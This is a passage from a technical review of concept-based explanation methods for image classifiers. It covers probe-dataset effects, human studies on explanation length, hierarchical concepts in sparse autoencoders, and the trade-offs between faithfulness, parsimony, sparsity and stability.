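When people supply the concepts, the choice of images matters as well as the number of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2023) examines methods that need a "probe" dataset, a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts. It uses two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene.

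The results differed greatly between the two datasets. A simple method that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields. NetDissect, a method that labels individual neurons, gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons compared. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, the ADE20k and Pascal directions for 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although both sets of directions detected their concepts fairly well.

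Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Their simple method may also have contributed, because it penalises extra concepts to keep explanations short. If two concepts usually appear together, it may keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice.

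They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's embeddings and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, the median was 2.3% for the labelled attributes and 65.9% for the species. One method explained the class "bathroom" (43.3%) using the concepts toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

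If a network can recognise a bathroom more easily than a bathtub, it is unlikely to identify bathrooms by first finding the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be correct unless its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network could combine hints of a shower, a bathtub and a countertop without detecting any of them reliably. If five cues are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The finding is still a good reason to doubt explanations that treat a single hard-to-learn concept as decisive.

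### How many concepts readers can handle

For their third finding, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw ten images. Three groups were given lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent in the image. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four possible classes, and the participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

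| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy in predicting the network's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row gives the accuracy of the class that scored highest based on the participants' answers. Perfect answers would have led to the network's prediction for every image, so the shortfall of about a third came from mistakes in recognising concepts.

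Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each length matched the network. Explanations with 16 concepts were the most popular, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts.

That limit is based on the recognition task and participants' preferences. Accuracy in predicting the network's output hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the differences were much smaller than the variation between participants, with standard deviations over 20 percentage points. Nobody attempted the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the study doesn't show where performance would break down. The interface also did the arithmetic, so the results don't show how many contributions people can weigh on their own.

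The study is also more relevant to parsimony than to sparsity, because participants went through the whole dictionary for every image, including the concepts that were absent. If an SAE had 8,000 concepts but showed a reader only the five most important, the reader's task would be very different, and the limit of 32 might not apply to the dictionary. The limit does apply fairly directly to anyone who has to check every concept by hand.

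Later papers on shorter explanations have done little to fill this gap. Kondapaneni and colleagues scored their ten heatmaps against a bird guide and left tests with readers for future work. Bhusal and colleagues list the lack of a human evaluation among FACE's limitations. Zhao and colleagues support the readability of PS-CBM with examples and with CEA, which is based on the assumption that fewer concepts are better.

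A useful study would vary the number of concepts per image and the size of the dictionary separately. Readers could see 5 or 30 concepts per image, drawn from a dictionary of 30 or 3,000, and then predict how the network would respond to an altered picture, such as the zebra without its stripes. If the size of the dictionary made no difference, parsimony would matter mainly to the people who name and check the concepts. If readers did worse with the larger dictionary even when they saw only five concepts per image, that would support PACE's requirement of both sparsity and parsimony.

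## Multi-level structure: scope, network layer or generality

Readers can manage a large dictionary by starting with a broad view and going into detail only where needed. In papers that offer explanations at several levels, a level is either a scope (the dataset, an image or a patch), a layer of the network, or a degree of generality (from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat").

### Dataset, image and patch

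PACE's levels differ in scope. The zebra picture's embedding, (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), is the average of its four patch embeddings. Averaging loses information, because four identical patches of (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) would give the same result. The patch level shows where each concept is, and the image level shows how much of it there is overall.

Neither shows what the classifier treats as stripes in general. Suppose the dataset has three flank patches, two at (1.6, 0, 0) and one, from a zebra in tall grass, at (1.0, 0, 0.3). If all three count equally, PACE's dataset-level concept is centred at (1.4, 0, 0.1), and its covariance shows that fainter stripes tend to come with more grass. If the patches nearest the centre included a striped deckchair, the reader would also learn that the concept isn't specific to zebras.

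At the image level, PACE weights the patches by attention and adds a constant from its prior for each concept. With the attention weights used earlier and a constant of 0.1, the shares of stripes, mane and grass become (0.62, 0.23, 0.15), compared with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for a plain average. But the part of PACE that predicts the label uses the plain average, so the shares shown to the reader differ from those that PACE trains to predict the class.

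Wang and colleagues rate CRAFT's multi-level structure "Partial" because they think it covers only patches and images. But *CRAFT* presents an explicit link between global and local explanations as an advantage over other concept methods. CRAFT takes all the images the network assigns to a class, such as "chain saw", cuts crops from them and runs NMF on the crops' embeddings. This produces one dictionary of concepts for the class, such as the engine, the saw blade and jeans, and CRAFT estimates the importance of each. It then uses the same dictionary to explain individual images and map where each concept appears.

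The rating therefore depends on whether CRAFT's usual class-wide dictionary counts as a dataset level. It does if dataset-level concepts only have to summarise many images, but not if all classes have to share them. *CRAFT* allows any set of images as the starting point, including a whole dataset, so the method isn't limited to one class. Wang and colleagues also present some of PACE's dataset-level concepts class by class, with three each for the albatross and two other birds. "Partial" seems a fair description of CRAFT's usual output but not of what the method can do.

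CRAFT also provides some evidence that a second level of scope can help readers. Participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. Some saw only the class-wide concepts, while others also saw maps showing where each concept appeared. The table gives average accuracy over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation | Class-wide concepts | Class-wide concepts and maps |
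|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 61.6% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Kinds of leaf | 75.2% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

The maps helped a lot with the biased classifier, probably because location matters when a classifier relies on something like the background. They made little difference for leaves. For foxes, participants did worse with either kind of explanation than with none.

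### Concepts from different layers

*CRAFT*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023, also has levels in the sense of network layers. A classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, so it gradually merges the embeddings of each class, and distinct concepts can blend together. For example, the last layer might have a single stripes concept where an earlier layer still separates broad body stripes from narrow leg stripes. CRAFT's recursive procedure tries to recover such differences:

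1. Find the class's concepts at a late layer.
2. Choose a concept that is hard to understand and keep the 10% of crops that activate it most.
3. Compute the embeddings of those crops at an earlier layer.
4. Run NMF on these embeddings to find sub-concepts.

Two experiments, with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, tested whether the sub-concepts made more sense than the original concepts. In one, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Laypeople were right 61.1% of the time with the original concepts and 67.0% with sub-concepts (p = 0.043). In the other, participants chose whether a crop fit better with a group of images for its concept or a group for its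 sub-concept. Both experts and laypeople chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

The second result is clearer but less informative. A sub-concept groups the crop with others that resemble it closely, so almost any sensible way of dividing the original group would produce a better match. A control that divided the same crops at the original layer would have shown how much of the improvement comes from going back to an earlier layer.

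The procedure links layers through shared images rather than through the network's computation, which is a more serious limitation. If most crops with strong stripes also show some savanna, "savanna" could appear as a sub-concept of stripes even if it has no effect on the later stripes concept. FaCT, by contrast, can trace a concept's activation exactly through the earlier layers, but only in a network designed to allow this.

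### Arranging concepts from broad to narrow

A single layer can represent concepts at different levels of generality, such as "animal" and "cat". *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) builds a dictionary from a hierarchy of concepts. For ImageNet, it uses WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. Each class's embedding is the average of its images' CLIP embeddings, and each broader concept's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the concepts directly below it.

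The dictionary contains the difference between each concept and its parent. An image of a cat then breaks down as

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

If we didn't subtract the parent's average from each concept's average, the shortest explanation of a cat picture would be "cat". In the toy example, suppose the average zebra is (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) and the average horse is (0, 1.2, 0.3). Their parent, "horse family", is (0.4, 0.8, 0.2). The zebra direction is then (0.4, −0.4, −0.1), which means more stripes, less mane and slightly less grass than the family average.

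Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a standard method for finding a sparse explanation, repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the unexplained part of the embedding. It searches the whole dictionary each time, so it may choose both "animal" and "vehicle" for one cat. The new method, HCEP, considers only the children of the last concept chosen. It also keeps several candidate paths open, so one early mistake doesn't ruin the explanation.

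This search should work well if related concepts lie close together and each difference is perpendicular to the parent. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a hierarchy with L levels and b children per concept needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions to meet their conditions. WordNet has 14 levels and at most 25 children per concept, so it needs at least 38 dimensions, and CLIP has 768. On ImageNet, the differences were close to perpendicular to their parents, while random pairings were not.

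The selection rule as printed seems to have a problem when a parent has exactly two children. If the only children of "horse family" are zebra and horse, their directions are exact opposites. Because the rule ignores the sign of the match, it would rate both directions equally for the zebra picture, which can be written as "horse family" plus one unit of the zebra direction or minus one unit of the horse direction. The code may handle this case separately.

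Nguyen and colleagues score explanations by precision, the share of selected concepts on the correct path, and recall, the share of the correct path that the method selects. If the correct path is animal, mammal, cat, selecting animal, mammal and vehicle scores two thirds on both. HCEP had higher precision and recall than the other interpretable methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also classified ImageNet images more accurately than they did when there were few training images per class. On artificial data with seven levels and 2,187 classes, it again recovered the paths better than OMP.

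These scores show that the explanations fit the hierarchy, but not that the hierarchy describes how the classifier works. In a tree, each class has only one path, so a program that classified the picture and then looked up the class in WordNet could also produce a correct path whenever the class was right. The scores are more informative about wrong predictions, because confusing a cat with a dog after reaching "mammal" is a smaller error than starting at "vehicle".

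### A hierarchy of decisions

Concept Flow Models build the hierarchy into a bottleneck. Wang and Paschke group classes with similar CLIP embeddings into a tree, so the tree is made of classes instead of concepts. Each internal node has its own small set of concepts and uses them to assign probabilities to its branches. For a cat, the first node might use "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose animals over vehicles, and a later one might use "whisker pads" to rule out frogs and birds. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned constant.

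If R concepts are spread evenly over m internal nodes, and each node has b branches in a balanced tree, the number of concepts along one path is at most about

(R / m) × log_b m

With 60 concepts, four nodes and two branches at each, this gives 15 × 2 = 30. With 16 nodes, it falls to 3.75 × 4 = 15. The bound assumes that each node's share of concepts is enough to separate its branches, which becomes harder as the tree grows. When the total number of concepts was fixed, deeper trees were less accurate.

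The table compares the model with LaBo, a flat bottleneck with the same candidate concepts and the same limit on their total number. The last column gives results for an ordinary linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings.

| Dataset | Concept flow: effective concepts | Concept flow: accuracy | LaBo: effective concepts | LaBo: accuracy | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 91.6% | 57.7 | 90.9% | 94.6% |
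| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 | 72.3% | 184.3 | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 45.8 | 84.6% | 190.6 | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 109.3 | 65.7% | 357.9 | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.1 | 70.8% | 369.4 | 69.9% | 75.3% |

The hierarchy matched or beat the flat bottleneck while using far fewer concepts per class. Some of the saving on CIFAR-10 may simply be because the four nodes had fewer concepts available. If the code follows the printed rule for allocating concepts to nodes, they received only about 32 of the 60 between them. Having fewer concepts would also give the model fewer opportunities for leakage. With random phrases as concepts, the hierarchy reached 76.5%, compared with 89.2% for a flat bottleneck.

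The bound also covers only the probability of one class. Suppose the first node gives animals 60% and vehicles 40%, the animal node gives cat 50%, and the vehicle node gives truck 90%. Ignoring the learned constants, truck beats cat by 36% to 30%. If the animal node had given cat 80%, cat would have won with 48%. The animal node's concepts therefore affected the choice of truck, although they aren't on truck's path.

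Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the tree makes sense. When Wang and Paschke grouped the classes at random, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, but from 71.2% to 60.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Even a sensible tree can use concepts that are absent from the image. The path for a photograph of a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks", which the bird did not have.

### Splitting and absorption

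Both methods start from a hierarchy, supplied or computed from the classes. An SAE has to learn any hierarchy along with its concepts, and this can go wrong in two ways. One is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad concept with several narrower ones, such as "zebra" and "donkey" in place of "horse family". The narrower concepts may be useful, but the reader loses the broad one.

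In absorption, the broad concept remains but stops firing in cases that a narrower concept covers. Suppose a horse has the embedding (1, 0) and a zebra has (1, 1), where the first coordinate stands for the horse family and the second for stripes. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), describing the zebra takes two active concepts. If the SAE replaces the second direction with (0.71, 0.71), it can describe the zebra with that concept alone. The cap on active concepts favors this replacement, but "horse family" then fires for horses and not for zebras. A reader who looked at the images that most activate "horse family" would see only horses and could easily miss the exception.

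Separating a narrow concept from the rest of its parent can be impossible, however large the dictionary is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that activate it. In an SAE whose concepts switch on independently, each concept covers one side of a flat boundary, and a combination covers the region where several overlap. This region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. If zebras lay between two groups of horses in embedding space, no combination could include both groups of horses and exclude the zebras.

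### Do SAEs learn real hierarchies?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of a learned hierarchy. It first scores the similarity among the images that activate each concept, then measures the links between concepts in six ways. The table illustrates these six measurements with the parent "horse family" and the child "zebra".

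| Measurement | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | images that activate "zebra" are more alike than those that activate "horse family" |
| Sibling similarity | "zebra" resembles the parent's other children, such as "donkey" |
| Implication | when "zebra" is active, "horse family" usually is too |
| Dominance | when both are active, "horse family" is usually at least as strong |
| Refinement | when "horse family" is active, at least one of its children often is too |
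| Correlation | "horse family" is stronger when its most active child is stronger |

They trained six kinds of SAE on embeddings from three image encoders. For five of these, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchy, making one concept the parent of another if it was nearly always active when the other was. The sixth, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built in. They used another 500,000 images for scoring. These are some of the hierarchies for CLIP:

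| SAE | Concepts in the hierarchy | Parents | Concepts at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Although the ordinary SAE was not trained to form a hierarchy, about a third of its concepts formed one that scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But its activations fitted the hierarchy poorly, since child concepts were seldom active alongside their parents and the activation strengths of the two were inconsistent with each other. Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits, which trains at several levels of sparsity at once, produced a hierarchy of substantial depth. MP-SAE, which picks its concepts one at a time, produced no hierarchy on CLIP.

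H-SAE is the clearest example of why checking that levels exist is not enough. Each of its 361 parents has exactly 16 children, and parents and children are active together, as the design intends. But its abstractness score was close to zero, so the children were nearly always broader than their parents or had no clear meaning.

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. For example, "zebra" might activate at 1.2 and "horse family" at 0.3 on a clear zebra picture, but at 0.5 and 0.8 on a blurred one. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed this milder form.

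One hierarchy sensibly divided birds into kinds and chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but strangely put angels among the birds. Another had a "pool" concept covering swimming pools and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. A person would not group the two from the pictures alone, but the grouping may describe CLIP accurately.

These scores miss the worst cases of absorption, because the hierarchy links a parent to a child only when the parent is usually active with the child. Under the abstractness score, a concept counts as broad if its images are dissimilar, so a meaningless concept that fires on unrelated images would also look broad. Grandien and colleagues checked this score and sibling similarity against ImageNet's known hierarchy, and they recommend inspecting the concepts as well.

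SAE concepts can also appear hierarchical when the data has no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made of overlapping clusters, none of which was a subtype of another. For each cluster, they identified the SAE concepts active on all its members, then found the whole region where those concepts were active together. They counted one cluster as the parent of another if its region contained all of the other. The regions of inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70–73% in the other direction. The inner clusters therefore looked like broader concepts only because of their position.

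Zhang and colleagues then tested the reverse case, in which a hierarchy certainly exists. They used 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and grouped word fragments into sets by their first letters. Every fragment that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so the "st" set lies inside the "s" set. They represented each set by the narrowest SAE concept that fired on at least 70% of its fragments. Of 58,104 nested pairs of sets, only 0.8% had concepts that were also properly nested. In 39% of pairs, both sets had the same concept, and in 29%, neither concept contained the other.

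Starting from the SAE's own concepts gave a better result. Each concept was matched with the narrowest other concept that covered at least 70% of its fragments. When the match was fairly specific, it was a genuine broader category 70% of the time, as with news media for Reuters and CNN. But for 87% of concepts, the only match was very broad. SAEs seem to learn some relations between broader and narrower concepts, though often not the ones a person would list. These tests used a language model, and spelling is an unusual kind of hierarchy, so the percentages may not hold for image classifiers.

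In the same experiment, absorption looks more like an overlap between two concepts than the usual picture of a child absorbing its parent. In one SAE, the concept for "s" missed 682 fragments that begin with "s", and 306 of these activated a concept for "st". That concept also fired on "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s", so it wasn't strictly a narrower version of "s". Across the SAEs, almost none of the absorbing concepts were contained in the concept they absorbed, and about half of the fragments that activated them began with a different letter.

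### Can agreement between levels be scored?

PACE's ratings only record which levels exist, so an explainer could produce unrelated numbers for the dataset, the image and the patch and still be rated "Full". Some graded measurements exist for levels of generality, including precision and recall from Nguyen and colleagues and six measurements from Grandien and colleagues. They don't apply to scope, because a patch isn't a narrower kind of image.

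For scope, using one level to predict what happens at another would be more informative than checking whether the image-level activations match the weighted sum of the patch activations. PACE computes one from the other, so a match would mostly confirm its arithmetic. In the toy classifier, a flank patch contributes 1.6 to the zebra logit of 3.7, and setting the patch's embedding to zero lowers the logit to 2.1, as predicted. In a vision transformer the patches exchange information, so removing one from the picture also changes the others, and the prediction could fail. The score would measure how closely the predicted and actual changes matched over many patches and images. It would still depend on removing part of a picture cleanly, which is difficult.

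This test would also detect an explainer that copied the image's activations, (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), to every patch. The copies average to the image's values, so the two levels appear to agree. But the copies imply that removing the grass patch would lower the zebra logit by 0.925, when the actual drop is 0.1.

A similar test would work for layers. It would remove a sub-concept such as "leg stripes" at the earlier layer, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the activation of the later "stripes" concept falls. Removing an unrelated concept of similar size would give a baseline. If "savanna" had become a sub-concept of "stripes" only because the two appear together, removing it should reduce the activation no more than the baseline does.

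These scores would measure whether the levels fit together, but not whether readers need all of them. Testing that need requires comparing readers who have an extra level with readers who don't. *CRAFT* made this comparison for its maps, which gave a large benefit in only one of three tasks.

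## Where the properties conflict

Each extra level makes an explanation longer, so multi-level structure can conflict with parsimony. Most pairs of the five properties seem to conflict in a similar way. A conflict may be unavoidable, meaning no explanation could satisfy both demands, or it may only reflect weaknesses in current methods. Distinguishing the two cases requires a trade-off curve, which gives the best score any explanation could reach on one property for each score on the other. Comparing existing methods can't supply this curve, because they may all fall short of it.

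Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, trace such curves for explanations that give each input feature a score. They minimise a weighted sum of penalties, one for each property, and move along the curve by changing the weights. For example, suppose a non-linear head gives stripes an effect of 4 on the zebra logit in one picture and 2 in a very similar picture. A perfectly faithful explanation reports 4 and 2, while a perfectly stable one reports the same number twice. If the explanation reports e and e′, the quantity to minimise is

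(e − 4)² + (e′ − 2)² + λ(e − e′)²

The solution keeps the average at 3 and shrinks the gap between the two numbers from 2 to 2/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.5, the gap is 1 and the explanation's numbers are 3.5 and 2.5. No other pair with a gap of 1 is closer to the true effects, so this conflict is unavoidable.

The conflict disappears when the effect is the same in every picture, as it is with a linear head. Tadesse and colleagues state that faithfulness, stability, low complexity and smoothness (similar features get similar scores) can't all be optimal at once unless the function is linear. Even linearity isn't enough. The toy zebra logit has constant effects of 4, 1 and 1, but their complexity penalty adds up the absolute values, so only an all-zero explanation, which would be unfaithful, minimises it.

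### Faithfulness and parsimony

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to test whether larger dictionaries give more faithful explanations. They refitted their seven methods to the Caltech-101 network with increasing numbers of concepts.

| Methods | Effect of adding concepts |
|---|---|
| MCD, HU-MCD | both errors fall steadily, then level off |
| SAE | errors fall at first, then oscillate |
| CDISCO, CRAFT, C-SHAP, ICE | little improvement, or a rise in one or both errors |

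They suggest choosing the number of concepts at the point where the curve levels off, instead of copying 10 or 25 from earlier papers. The ranking also changed with the number of concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few, so its lead in the main benchmark depends on the choice of five per class.

The methods that got worse don't demonstrate an unavoidable conflict. Adding an eleventh concept with zero importance to a ten-concept explanation leaves the surrogate's output unchanged, so the lowest achievable error never rises with the number of concepts. A method whose error does rise is using its concepts badly. The SAE's oscillation may have a similar cause, since each dictionary size needs a new training run and SAEs vary a lot between runs. MCD improved steadily, but its concepts are subspaces, so five of them can contain many more than five directions. Plotting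 error against the number of directions would be fairer to the other methods.

Fel and colleagues got similarly mixed results for the match between concept directions and the head's weight vectors. On ConvNeXt, going from 512 to 32,000 concepts greatly improved the match for the loosest archetypal SAE but not for a TopK SAE. Adding random directions would raise the average cosine by only about 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the improvement. On a ResNet-50, however, the same archetypal SAE did almost as well with 512 concepts as with 32,000. Kumar and Ahuja object that this measure uses only the single best match for each class and doesn't translate into a prediction error.

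Faithfulness may not need many concepts. In the toy classifier, the zebra logit minus the horse logit is 4s − 2m. This margin determines the probabilities, so a single concept pointing along (4, −2, 0) reproduces them exactly for every picture. But that concept means something like "striped, with not much mane", and the reader learns little more than that it favours zebra. If every concept must be something people can name, the dictionary needs both stripes and mane. With stripes alone, the margin for the original picture is 3.2 instead of 2.4, and the probability of zebra is 96% instead of 92%. The conflict is therefore between faithfulness, parsimony and meaningful concepts, and PACE's list doesn't include meaningfulness.

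*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose how faithful and how understandable an explanation should be. One part of the explanation estimates labelled concepts, such as "bed", from the network's embedding, and the other predicts the network's output from a small number of those concepts. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the two parts.

The user can fit the explanation to all the class scores or only to the predicted class, which is less faithful. The concept values can be unrestricted numbers, probabilities, or yes-or-no labels, which are the easiest to understand. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried all six combinations on a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's output and the network's, so lower is better.

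| Concept values | Indoor or outdoor: all scores | Indoor or outdoor: predicted class | 16 scene groups: all scores | 16 scene groups: predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Unrestricted numbers | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

They conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful. The columns for all scores mostly support this, since unrestricted numbers did best in both, but probabilities did worse than yes-or-no labels on the indoor-outdoor task. When the explanation imitated only the predicted class, unrestricted numbers did worst on that task, though these distances are hard to interpret because the explanation wasn't trained to match the scores.

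The experiment also doesn't directly test parsimony, because the number of concepts stayed at 16 for the indoor-outdoor task and 32 for the others. As a test of understandability, it changes both the form of the concept values and their source, since the yes-or-no labels come from human annotators and the other values come from the network's embedding. If the network fails to detect a bed, the label still marks the bed as present, and the explanation can't reproduce the network's mistake. Rounding the network's own values to yes or no would separate the effect of using simpler values from the effect of relying on annotators. Unrestricted numbers may also have an unfair advantage, because they can carry information beyond the concept's label, as in a leaky bottleneck. Ramaswamy and colleagues raise this possibility.

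The study's most worrying finding is that the settings changed which concepts appeared. With yes-or-no labels, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against "bedroom") and pillow when the explanation imitated all the scores. When it imitated only the predicted class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Two settings typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a scene. A user who chooses a simpler explanation may therefore get a different account of the network, not just a rougher version of the same one.

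To measure how much of this conflict is unavoidable, one could start from a pool of concepts that people have already checked and search, at each dictionary size, for the concepts and importances with the lowest SURF error. If the error stayed high with 20 concepts, the network's decisions would need more than 20 of the concepts in that pool. If the error fell far below that of existing methods, the conflict would be due to those methods.

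### Faithfulness and sparsity

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al.) plots reconstruction error against the number of active concepts for ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and a standard ViT. At the same sparsity, all three kinds of SAE tested had lower errors than two variants of NMF, an older method. NMF's extra error was therefore not an unavoidable result of sparsity.

Every method still loses some faithfulness when it uses fewer concepts, because allowing more active concepts can only lower the smallest possible error. But this is the loss in describing an embedding, and the loss in explaining a decision can be much smaller. For example, a zebra in long grass might have the embedding (0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The table shows what happens if the explanation may use only one concept.

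| Concepts kept | Squared reconstruction error | Zebra logit minus horse logit | Probability of zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0 | 1.6 | 83% |
| grass | 0.29 | 0 | 50% |
| stripes | 0.85 | 2.0 | 88% |

A method that minimises reconstruction error would keep the grass, which has no effect on the choice between zebra and horse. Keeping the stripes instead nearly triples the reconstruction error but explains the prediction much better.

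Kumar and Ahuja argue that no clear rule converts reconstruction error into prediction error. With a linear head, though, reconstruction error does limit how far off the margin can be. The limit is the length of the reconstruction error times 4.47, the length of (4, −2, 0). Keeping only the grass leaves a reconstruction error of length 0.54, so the margin could be off by up to 2.4, and it is off by 1.6. Keeping only the stripes leaves a length of 0.92 and a limit of 4.1, but the margin is off by just 0.4. A nearly perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees a nearly perfect margin, but the margin error from a poor reconstruction can be large or small. Very sparse explanations usually reconstruct embeddings poorly, so reconstruction error is least informative for the explanations that are easiest to read.

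Some researchers instead feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the network and measure the change in its output, often with KL divergence. Kumar and Ahuja accept this measure for comparing SAEs, but they think its values are too hard to interpret for judging whether any one SAE is faithful enough.

The conflict is still unavoidable when a decision depends on many small contributions, as it did in the LaBo bottleneck. One could use a fixed dictionary to measure how often this happens in ordinary classifiers. For each image, one would add all the active concepts to an empty explanation in two orders. One order starts with the highest activations, which a TopK SAE keeps, and the other with the largest contributions to the margin between the two leading classes. If five concepts in the second order reproduced the probabilities as well as fifty in the first, most of the apparent conflict would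 come from choosing the wrong concepts. If it took fifty concepts in either order, a list of five would be misleading however one chose it.

### Faithfulness and stability

A faithful explanation has to change when the prediction changes, and we can calculate the smallest change required. Let f(x) be the quantity to explain, such as the classifier's margin between zebra and horse, and let E(x) be the explanation, a list of concept activations. A surrogate S computes a margin from the explanation. Its Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in the explanation. Suppose the surrogate's margin is within d of the classifier's for both a picture x and an altered copy x′.

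One can then get from f(x) to f(x′) in three steps. Going from f(x) to the surrogate's margin for x is a change of at most d. Going from there to the surrogate's margin for x′ is a change of at most L‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, and going on to f(x′) adds at most d again. Therefore

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 2d + L‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

and, after rearranging,

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≥ (|f(x) − f(x′)| − 2d) / L

Suppose altering the zebra picture moves its embedding from (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The margin falls from 2.4 to −0.4, so the classifier now predicts horse. The surrogate 4s − 2m has L = √(4² + 2²) = 4.47 and reproduces the margin exactly, so d = 0. Because the margin changes by 2.8, the activations must move by at least 2.8/4.47 = 0.626. They move by 0.632. On PACE's stability measure, which divides by the original length of 0.9, this explanation scores 0.70, and no exact explanation with this surrogate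 could score below 0.69 on this pair.

If the explanation stayed fixed instead, the surrogate would have to give both pictures the same margin. The best compromise is 1.0, which is off by 1.4 for each picture and gives both a 73% probability of zebra, whereas the classifier gives them 92% and 40%. An explanation that stays fixed when the classifier's prediction changes is unfaithful to at least one of the two predictions.

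The bound also shows how an inaccurate explanation can look stable. If 2d is larger than the change in the margin, the minimum change in the explanation is zero. PACE had one of its best stability scores, 0.05, on the Cars dataset, where its surrogate's predictions differed from the ViT's on half the test images. This doesn't show that PACE was too stable, but a stability score should be reported with an accuracy score.

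Scaling is another way around the bound. Dividing every activation by ten and multiplying every importance by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, but the explanation moves by only 0.063. PACE's ratio corrects for this because the length of the original explanation shrinks too. But adding a useless concept, with an activation of 10 in every picture and an importance of zero, would still lower the stability score from 0.70 to 0.06 without making the explanation any steadier.

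*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) shows that, in the extreme case, minimising an explanation's sensitivity to small input changes produces a trivial explanation that is the same for every input. The paper also describes cases where faithfulness and stability improve together. Under some assumptions, smoothing an explanation is guaranteed to make it more faithful, and retraining the model to resist adversarial inputs can improve both properties.

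A theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) helps explain why. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst error near a given input is at least the difference between their sensitivities. Making such an explanation more stable may therefore also make it more faithful.

K-means, for example, can reassign a patch from stripes to mane when the patch's coordinates move by only 0.03, although those coordinates give the margin exactly. Nearly all of this instability comes from the method, so removing it would not reduce faithfulness.

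To show how much of a method's instability exceeds the minimum, researchers could report the change in the classifier's margin, the surrogate's error and the distance the explanation moved for each pair of pictures. The further a method is above the minimum, the more it could be stabilised without losing accuracy.

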